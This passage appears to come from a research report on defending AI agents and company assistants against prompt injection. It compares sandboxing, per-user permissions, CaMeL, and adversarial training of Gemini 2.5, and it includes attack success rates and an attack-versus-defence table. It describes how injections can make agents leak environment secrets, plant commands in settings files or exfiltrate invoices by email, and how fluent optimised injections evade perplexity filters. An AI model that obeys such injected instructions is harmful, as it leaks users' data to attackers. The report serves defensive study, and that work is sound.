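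These controls are hard to get right for agents. Engineers usually keep passwords and keys out of files by placing them in a program's environment, a set of values held in memory. That works when only the company's code runs there, but an attacker can get an agent that runs commands to print them all. Removing the agent's command tool may not be enough. NVIDIA points out that an agent that can write files can put a command in a settings file, and another program may run it later.

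Agents also make it harder to tell who is making a request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there, so security staff have to verify on whose behalf it is acting. An agent might have full access to an employee's email for a request that needs only one message.

Even a well-configured sandbox leaves open the routes an agent needs for its work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that the company allows to send email. An injection can make it send out confidential data in a message that looks normal. CaMeL can block such a message because its interpreter tracks where the data came from, which a network filter does not do.

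The cost of these controls is mostly ordinary engineering, and delay is rarely a problem. How much they reduce usefulness depends on the product. An assistant that draws charts from company data hardly needs the internet, but a coding agent that can install packages only from an approved source will sometimes have to wait for a person to approve a new one.

Most of this calls for adoption rather than new research, since the flaws and their fixes are well known. Researchers can still contribute, for example by finding ways to derive a narrow set of permissions from each request, so that an employee who asks for a summary doesn't also give the assistant permission to send email.

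### Training models to resist

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked on earlier models. Shi and colleagues describe how the team did it:

1. They invented a large and varied set of conversations in which the model used tools and had private information available.
2. They ran automated attacks to produce injections that worked, then had a model adapt these into thousands more.
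3. They produced a safe answer for each case, in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked, and trained the new model on these answers. They also used reinforcement learning.

They then attacked the new model afresh with three methods. TAP and a similar method called Actor-Critic write injections in fluent English. Beam Search is the random-token search that the team had chosen over GCG. In each test the attacker wanted the user's passport number. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool:

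| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Success rates fell by an average of 85 percentage points for Beam Search and 29 points for the two fluent attacks. The new model improved least against the injections that most resemble handwritten ones. The training may not explain all of these results, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater ability made it easier to attack in plain language.

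This is the closest available evidence on whether training on optimised attacks also helps against handcrafted ones. It suggests that the benefit depends on what the optimised attacks look like. Resistance to random tokens is weak evidence of resistance to a polite office memo. A model trained on fluent machine-written injections should do better against similar injections written by people, but Shi and colleagues didn't test the trained model against human attackers.

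Gemini 2.5 also did much better against old attacks than new ones. Injections built for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92 per cent of the time on that model but only 18 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5. If the team had tested only those injections, the problem would have looked nearly solved.

A written warning was surprisingly useful. Shi and colleagues followed the untrusted text with an instruction not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, the TAP attack succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time against the trained model without the warning and 6.2 per cent with it. Against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, it succeeded 10.8 per cent of the time. But a company can't give that instruction to an assistant whose job includes sending private information to the right people. Shi and colleagues also caution that the warning may work better in their simple tests, where an attacker needs only one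 action, than against longer attacks.

Adversarial training did not noticeably reduce Gemini 2.5's usefulness. The model matched other leading models in a public ranking based on users' votes. Researchers have usually had worse results with image classifiers, as did Google when it tried adversarial training on Magika, the file classifier in Gmail.

*LocalAlign* (2026) argues that training a model on the injections it finds hardest to resist may also teach it to resist attacks that nobody has thought of. But running a gradient-based search like GCG's for every training example takes more than 10,000 times as much computation as usual training, so *LocalAlign* looks for ways to produce strong examples with less computation.

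*SecPO* (2026) instead produces a training set that other developers can use without running any attacks themselves, which would save them a lot of computing. Its training method starts with about 19,000 examples containing a fixed injection and improves the injections over 30 rounds while a small Llama model learns to resist them. Because the injections are tuned to that model's weak points, they may miss those of another model.

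### Evidence that would settle more

Better evidence would help companies and funders choose among the other three lines of work, though it would not stop any attacks directly. Much of this evidence would be cheap to collect.

Incident reports could record separately how the attacker got in, what the model did and which control failed. The two public entries for the Cline breach, for example, would then have listed the same causes.

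Investigators also need the text the model received, including anything hidden from human readers, so that they could replay it on a copy of the product and then reword it. An injection that still works when reworded didn't depend on optimised wording, while one that fails after any small change probably did. Random tokens are easier to spot because a language model assigns them very low probability, but fluent machine-written injections don't stand out this way. When Shi and colleagues filtered out improbable text, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless text, the best attack still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

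Even moderately better investigations would be informative. In the earlier calculation, when each gradient-based attack had a 5 per cent chance of being identified, as many as 58 could have occurred without any appearing in the record. Raising that chance to 50 per cent cut the number to four.

Red teams could make their results easier to interpret by sometimes continuing after a simple attack works. A team that tested 100 products could pick ten at random and try both handcrafted and optimised attacks on each, regardless of whether the first one works. It could also record its testers' hours, experience and failed attempts. Shi and colleagues report that an attacker could produce a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10, but that figure is for an attacker who already has the software. AISI's hours per jailbreak and FAR.AI's dollar estimates are useful because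 they cover two different parts of what an attacker spends in total.

Saved inputs may contain customers' private messages, and attackers can copy a published injection. Companies are also reluctant to publicise their failures. They might be more willing to send full details in confidence to an organisation that published only the totals.

### The company assistant, attack by attack

The table applies the three kinds of defence to the company assistant, assuming the company has set each one up correctly. Permissions and isolation have separate columns. "CaMeL" includes its policy checks, and "training" means training whichever model the attack targets.

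| Attack | CaMeL | Per-user permissions | Sandbox and blocked connections | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised injection tells the assistant to forward an invoice during a summary | Stopped | Untouched | Untouched | Made harder |
| White text adds a malicious link to the summary | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Made harder |
| Handwritten injection makes the model write code that takes over the server | Stopped | Made harder | Stopped | Made harder |
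| Hidden text adds confidential data to a reply the employee asked for | Made harder | Untouched | Untouched | Made harder |
| Employee asks what the directors earn | Untouched | Stopped | Untouched | Untouched |
| Altered attachment gets past the malware filter | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Made harder |
| Employee disguises a request for help making a weapon | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Made harder |

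Per-user permissions don't prevent the invoice theft because the employee is allowed to read the invoice and send email, and the injected instructions run with the employee's permissions. Blocking connections doesn't prevent it either, since the invoice leaves by email. CaMeL doesn't stop the malicious link because the attacker's text can still influence what the second model writes. Removing links to unapproved sites is a simple additional control that would close this gap.

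Training is the only defence that applies to six of the seven attacks, but it isn't certain to stop any of them. The other defences stop some attacks completely and do nothing about others. A company that could adopt only one defence would probably start with permissions, because exploiting weak permissions takes no skill and the remedy is well understood. A company that had already fixed its permissions would get more from a design like CaMeL, particularly if its assistant can send messages without asking.

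### How each side would answer

The product red teams can reasonably object to using the table to argue for more research on models, because two of its columns consist of controls that companies could install now, and NVIDIA keeps finding products without them. CaMeL also supports their view that security should come from the whole system. It stops the optimised injection without making either of its models more robust, so progress on gradient-based attacks would add nothing in that row.

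If the economic argument is right, what each defense costs matters as well as what it stops. Suppose the company's staff make 100,000 requests a year and tokens cost $1 per million. CaMeL's extra 65,700 tokens per request would cost $6,570 a year, less than the $10,000 the thief hoped to get from a single invoice. The delay would cost more, because an extra 75 seconds per request adds up to about 2,100 hours a year, or $84,000 if staff paid $40 an hour waited idly. At ToolFence's speed, the delay would cost about $4,400. The prices are invented and the measurements come from different tests, but they suggest that researchers could do a lot for security by making existing designs faster. A company could also use the slow design only for requests that involve both text from strangers and the ability to send something.

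Raff and colleagues cite a study in which only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. If so few companies will build their own, most of the benefit has to come from the handful of developers who train models for everyone else. These developers can justify the cost more easily, since one like Google can spread it over every product built on Gemini.

Researchers who study the strongest attacks would point to the bottom two rows. A permission check works when software can tell which actions are allowed without understanding the content. A malware filter can't work this way, because anyone may send an attachment and the filter must judge what is in it. Removing Magika from Gmail would have let other malware through, because the classifier let Gmail send 11 per cent more files to specialised scanners. In their study of Gmail, Nasr and colleagues aimed to make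 the model strong enough that it was no longer the weakest part of the system, even if some attacks remained possible. They used gradients to find the weakness and to check the repair.

Refusing dangerous requests has the same difficulty. When someone asks for instructions for a weapon, the answer itself is harmful, and the model needs no tools or private data to give it. A developer can restrict some subjects to vetted customers, which is a kind of permission. But a model still has to recognise the subject before any software can apply the rule, and a person who expects a refusal will try to disguise the subject.
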